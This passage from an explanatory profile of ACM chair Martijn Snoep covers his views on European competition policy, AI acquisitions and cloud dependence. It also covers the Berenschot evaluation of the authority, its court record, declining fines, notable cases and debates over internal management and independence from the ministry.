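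Such agreements can look like cartels, but Snoep argues that they increase competition by creating a supplier that would not otherwise exist. This argument is convincing where Europe has no serious supplier, but harder to apply once one exists. He did not specify how much of the demand buyers may combine, or for how long.

He does not extend this tolerance to mergers between large European rivals. In Boyce's *Companies seeking 'European options' to see Dutch competition guidance* (2025), he said it was too early to talk of "European champions" when many markets lacked even European "options". By March 2026 the ACM was extending its guidance to resilience and autonomy. It was also working with the Dutch regulators for data protection, digital infrastructure, media and financial conduct so that companies could get joint advice on their plans.

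### AI, cloud services and large technology companies

Snoep's clearest warning about AI and competition concerns takeovers. In the March 2026 speech, he named AI as one of the fast-moving sectors where buying a small, innovative firm can remove a future European competitor before it can grow. These deals can escape review because such firms often have little turnover, so he argued for call-in powers across the EU. He did not name an AI takeover that had done this.

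His other concern is dependence on large American cloud providers. In July 2025 he described how companies and government bodies that store their data with one of them also come to rely on its other services, from word processing to advanced AI models, which makes switching difficult or expensive. He asked who controls the "kill switch", since the American government will always have more control over these providers than European governments do. A 2022 ACM market study had already found a risk that Dutch customers would become locked in, and the ACM's *State of the Market* covered cloud services again.

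His language has since become stronger. In *A call for European choices*, an essay written after April 2026, Snoep compared Europe to a football team whose opponents have started using their hands. He still wanted Europe to follow the rules and develop alternatives, but added that "selective rule-breaking can be justifiable to protect sovereignty". His examples were protection for strategic industries and government purchasing that favours European digital services. He said such steps must be proportionate and help restore a rules-based order.

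In MLex's *Big Tech antitrust breaches are better prevented than cured*, he also proposed an order that national regulators could use against large technology companies to prevent an abuse or stop it quickly, without establishing an infringement or imposing a fine. He expected companies to cooperate more readily if they faced no penalty. The drawback is that an order without a fine deters less, and he himself cites deterrence as a reason for high fines on cartels.

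The essay also deals with AI's influence on people's choices. Digital platforms constantly test which designs and messages keep users engaged or make them buy, and they aim these at ever smaller groups. Snoep argues that AI makes the testing faster and the targeting more precise, even without human involvement, and that it blurs the line between fact and fiction. He raises the possibility of a licence for digital services, which the authorities could withdraw if a company broke the law. He expects many readers to find that excessive, but suggests it might be more proportionate for services aimed at children. He also considers the option of doing nothing, recalling that his parents worried about how much television he watched in the 1970s and that he "turned out just fine".

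## How has the ACM performed under him, and what do critics say?

The fullest assessment of the ACM under Snoep is mostly positive. It is the evaluation that the law requires every five years, which the consultancy Berenschot completed on 19 May 2026. It covers April 2020 to March 2025, all within his first term. Vunderink and colleagues concluded that the ACM had been effective and, as far as they could tell, efficient. They were judging the authority, though, and its three board members decide by majority vote, so few of the results are Snoep's alone.

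### How Berenschot reached its verdict

The researchers read public and internal documents, collected figures, analysed press coverage and held twenty interviews, some with groups. The economics ministry commissioned the work and set up a steering committee of two ministry officials and three ACM employees. The committee commented on drafts, but the researchers decided what to change.

At the ACM's request, one of its committee members also sat in on the interviews with ACM staff and took notes. Vunderink and colleagues called this unusual, because it could make people less candid, but they could not establish whether it had. The outside interviewees came from telecoms (KPN and VodafoneZiggo), post (PostNL) and rail (NS, the network manager ProRail and the passengers' organisation Rover). None came from an energy supplier, online platform or general consumer organisation.

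The positive verdict is based mainly on the ACM's activity and its record in court, because nobody has a good measure of its effect on markets. Until 2022 the ACM estimated each year how much money its work had saved consumers, mostly through lower prices. The last two estimates were about €525 million for 2021 and €290 million for 2022. It then dropped the calculation, which relied on many assumptions and missed effects such as better information or more innovation. It now evaluates about ten individual interventions a year, which is probably a better way to learn what works but gives no total to compare with the ACM's costs. Ministry officials told the researchers that the new studies were still rather unstructured and arbitrary.

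Parts of the evaluation also don't match its annex. The text gives 41,000 to 48,000 reports from businesses in a normal year, while the annex gives about 4,500 to 6,100. According to the text, customers became slightly more satisfied with phone and email contact, but three of the four scores in the annex fell between 2020 and 2024. The ACM decided 60% of objections on time in 2024, which the evaluation calls a clear improvement on earlier years, although the figure for 2020 was 66%. These slips don't change the overall conclusion, but they are a reason to rely on the annex where the two differ.

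Berenschot made three recommendations:

- The ACM should link its priorities more clearly to the effects it wants in markets, and explain what its work achieves.
- It should regularly review its existing tasks with the ministries, and simplify or stop those that no longer justify the effort.
- It should make its procedures more predictable, transparent and consistent across departments.

In a letter to parliament of 2 July 2026 from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, Herbert endorsed all three.

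### The record in court

Between 2020 and 2024, courts wholly or largely upheld 102 of the 139 ACM decisions they reviewed on first appeal, or 73%. The yearly figures in the annex contain five fewer defeats, which would raise the rate to 76%. The ACM's target is an average of 75%, which lies between the two figures. The ACM does not aim for 100%, because it is willing to take legal risks when the law is unclear and a market problem needs attention.

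The ACM did better than average in competition cases, wholly or largely winning 33 of 39 on first appeal and 21 of 22 on further appeal. In all its other fields together, it won only 5 of 13 further appeals. It did worst in telecoms and post, with two wins and four defeats. The numbers are small, and Vunderink and colleagues warned that the differences may reflect the type of decision and the law in each sector.

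Snoep is responsible for both competition and legal affairs, so the competition record is partly his. But nine of the 21 wins on further appeal came in 2020, and such cases usually take years to reach that stage, so some of the credit probably belongs to the board under Fonteijn. Much of it probably also belongs to the investigators and lawyers who built the cases. A high success rate can also mean that an authority brings only cases it expects to win.

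### Why did the fines dry up?

The sharpest criticism of the ACM's recent record concerns enforcement. In 2025 the ACM imposed one fine and opened 59 formal investigations, far fewer than in any of the previous five years. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Berenschot's annex, and those for 2025 come from Herbert's letter.

| Year | Investigations opened | Of which competition | Companies and managers fined | Total fines | Competition fines |
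|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 156 | 6 | 13 | €84.5 million | €82.5 million |
| 2021 | 113 | 3 | 15 | €65.7 million | €63.2 million |
| 2022 | 156 | 7 | 12 | €31.7 million | €29.2 million |
| 2023 | 236 | 12 | 12 | €12.6 million | €10.7 million |
| 2024 | 167 | 12 | 13 | €15.3 million | €59,000 |
| 2025 | 59 | | 1 fine | | |

Herbert compared the single fine with 12 to 15 fines a year from 2021 to 2024. Those earlier figures count every company and manager fined, so one cartel case can add several to the total, but the drop is still large.

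The ACM told the ministry that the lack of fines was a coincidence and not a policy. It attributed the fall in investigations to the stage its existing cases had reached and to its greater use of other instruments. These include binding instructions, promises from companies, warnings, guidance, letters to whole sectors and talks with trade associations. The ACM can often use them without opening a formal investigation.

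Competition fines had already fallen four years in a row, so coincidence is a less convincing explanation for them than for a change in a single year. Annual totals can swing because a few large cases dominate them and the size of a fine depends on a company's turnover. The people Berenschot interviewed had noticed a shift in priorities from cartels to market power, including that of digital platforms. This shift fits Snoep's own arguments, and competition is his portfolio, so his influence is easier to see here than almost anywhere else in the figures. The shift could also reduce fines unintentionally, if cases about market power more often end in an order or a promise.

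The fall in investigations is harder to attribute to him. The ACM opened 108 fewer investigations in 2025 than in 2024, but only 12 of the 2024 investigations concerned competition, so at least 96 of the fall came from other fields. Consumer protection usually accounts for most investigations, and Ridderbos took charge of it in January 2025.

Herbert agreed that fines are not a goal in themselves, but said they help deter companies from breaking the law. She will keep watching the balance between hard and soft measures, and asked the ACM to keep reflecting on it. Some of Berenschot's interviewees also thought the ACM was too slow to move on to tougher measures, while others praised informal action for getting consumers quick results. The evidence doesn't show which view is right, because the effects of soft measures are particularly difficult to assess.

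The next few years should test the ACM's explanation that fines were rare in 2025 by coincidence. The ACM opened fewer investigations that year, so fewer cases could end in a fine in 2026 or 2027. If fines remain rare, that explanation will be difficult to maintain.

### Apple, the mail and the power grid

Fines also don't reflect some of the ACM's most important work. In 2021 it found that Apple was abusing its dominance through the payment terms it imposed on dating apps in the Dutch App Store. It ordered Apple to change them, with a penalty for every week of delay, and explained publicly why it had chosen this over a fine. The penalties reached their maximum of €50 million in 2022. The table above excludes this amount because Dutch law treats such penalties separately from fines. The Rotterdam district court upheld the ACM's decision in June 2025. Berenschot found that press coverage of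 the case was mostly positive about the ACM's willingness to take on a large technology company.

The ACM has also been willing to block mergers. Companies notified it of 674 between 2020 and 2024, and it cleared nearly all of them after a first review. Of the applications that reached a decision after a full investigation, it approved twelve and refused six. Its best-known refusal was in 2023, when it stopped the broadcaster RTL from merging with its rival Talpa. In 2026 it blocked Glaspoort, a joint venture of KPN and the pension investor APG, from taking over fibre networks. These decisions fit Snoep's view that preventing market power is better than trying to control it later, though the whole board made each one.

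A minister can still overrule the ACM's refusal of a merger, as happened early in Snoep's tenure. In September 2019 the ACM refused to let PostNL buy Sandd, its main competitor in delivering mail. Later that month Keijzer, who had signed Snoep's appointment the year before, allowed the purchase on grounds of public interest. The Rotterdam district court annulled her permit in 2020, and the appeals tribunal in The Hague also ruled against it in 2022. By then PostNL had long since absorbed Sandd, so the rulings did not restore it as a competitor.

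The ACM's role on the power grid was more controversial. Because the grid is full in many places, the ACM drew up rules that let some applicants move ahead in the queue for a connection based on their importance to society. Berenschot counted 207 articles about the rules, ranging in tone from neutral to critical, compared with 58 about the Apple case. Businesses, municipalities and trade associations questioned whether a regulator should make such choices. In March 2025 the appeals tribunal ruled that the ACM had to justify its priorities better, but left the rules in force until 1 January 2026. Energy is Leijten's responsibility, so this case reflects less directly on Snoep.

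### What companies complain about

The companies in Berenschot's interviews respected the ACM's expertise and found its staff easy to reach. Their complaints were mostly about procedure. They received large requests for information, sometimes from several departments at once, and did not always know why the ACM needed it. They found merger reviews hard to predict, because new questions could arrive late and pause the review period. Some also objected to the wording of press releases about them. The ACM shows companies the text beforehand but decides the final wording.

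The ACM replied that careful procedure takes time and that the companies themselves cause some of the delays. This is partly fair, since the law requires it to hear both sides. But the ACM misses its own deadlines. It decided only 21% of objections in competition cases on time in 2023, and 80% in 2024. It has made some effort to reduce the burden of its rules. According to Herbert's letter, it recently withdrew 20 of its policy rules, about a quarter of the total, because they no longer added anything.

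Staff turnover makes these problems worse. Between 10% and 12% of the ACM's employees left in a typical year, compared with 5.6% to 6.9% across central government. Companies noticed that their contacts kept changing and doubted whether the ACM was retaining enough experience.

Consumers and businesses rated the ACM's general reputation at an average of 7 out of 10, the same as in the previous survey. People who deal with it directly raised their score from 6.6 to 7. Vunderink and colleagues questioned whether a 7 was high enough, given that the ACM had adopted a strategy in 2021 to improve its image.

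In September 2026, Snoep won the Gouden Peer, a competition law prize and one of the few recent judgements of him personally rather than of the ACM. The prize is evidence of esteem within the profession, but it doesn't show how well the ACM has handled enforcement.

### Rapid growth and weak internal management

The ACM grew by 32%, from 577 full-time posts at the end of 2021 to 761 at the end of 2025, though it had 784 at the end of 2024. The growth came mainly from new work on energy and digital services. Between January 2020 and January 2025, the energy department grew from 84 to 166 posts, partly because it took over work from the consumer department. The competition department grew only from 98 to 105. Spending on the organisation rose from €69.5 million in 2020 to €114.4 million in 2024, including an increase from €2.8 million to €14.7 million for temporary outside staff.

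Two outside reviews found weaknesses in the ACM's internal management. In 2023 the accountancy firm KPMG, which the ACM had hired, found no central management of risks, no overall strategic plan and an unclear division of roles. The ACM started an improvement programme early in 2024. In January 2025 the consultancy PwC reported to the ACM and the ministry that the ACM's IT, information management and finances still fell short of central government standards, and that the amount spent on each task could not be traced. This weakens Berenschot's finding that the ACM is efficient, which relied partly on these earlier studies.

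In a separate advisory report, *Advies sturing en governance Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, De Leeuw, Borstlap and Bovens (2025) noted that the ACM did not fully comply with privacy and information security rules, lacked an auditor's check and had no well-founded budget for future years.

This is probably the weakest part of the ACM's record under Snoep. He had been chair for more than four years when KPMG reported, and the board is responsible for running the ACM. PwC also blamed the ministry, because it and the ACM had both put supervision ahead of internal management. The ministry also controlled some of the staffing and money that the board needed to fix the problems. In 2025 the ACM combined its fixes into a single plan, and the government's audit service is monitoring its progress.

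### Should the ACM be fully separate from the ministry?

The government left the ACM's staff with the ministry in 2013 because it wanted few new independent bodies and thought this would make it easier to share services with other departments. The merger of the ACM's three predecessors was supposed to save up to 9%. Snoep had called for a merger in 2010, while he was running De Brauw. In an article with the economist Barbara Baarsma, he urged the government to combine the three authorities with the health care regulator, which stayed separate.

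De Leeuw and colleagues concluded that the arrangement no longer works well enough. They recommended making the ACM a legal entity with its own staff and budget. The cabinet would appoint the board by royal decree, and the Advisory Board would become a statutory supervisor that nominates board members and assesses their work. The change would also make the ACM, instead of the state, liable for damages.

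De Leeuw and colleagues mainly argued that the ACM's independence should not depend on everyone's good intentions. The ACM supervises parts of government, including the economics ministry, yet that ministry has a say in the careers of the ACM's senior managers. The ACM must also ask the ministry for extra money during the year, and cuts to the ministry's budget can affect the ACM. They did not accuse anyone of abusing this position. They also pointed out that EU law sets strict requirements for the independence of energy regulators.

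The ministry officials Berenschot spoke to were less worried. They had not seen the ACM struggle to act independently, and some thought clearer agreements about roles would be enough. ACM staff had no concrete evidence of interference either, but were concerned about how independent they felt and appeared. The 2025 reappointments better illustrate the practical risk. The ministry took so long over Snoep's and Leijten's new terms that the Advisory Board stepped in without being asked. Berenschot found no substantive reason for the delay and attributed it to procedure, including a change of minister. It thought the delay could have endangered the ACM's continuity.

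The ACM and the ministry also disagree about funding. The ACM wants a fixed budget for several years and says it cannot absorb a drop in funding expected from 2028. The ministry replies that the permanent tasks have permanent funding, and that the drop is only the end of temporary money for IT and other internal repairs. A separate legal status would not settle the dispute, because the minister would still have to approve the budget.

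De Leeuw and colleagues advised fixing internal management before making the change, and allowed two to three years for the whole process. When Berenschot finished its evaluation fifteen months later, officials had worked on the recommendations, but the government had not started the formal decision process. Herbert's letter of July 2026 covered the internal fixes and did not mention a separate legal status.
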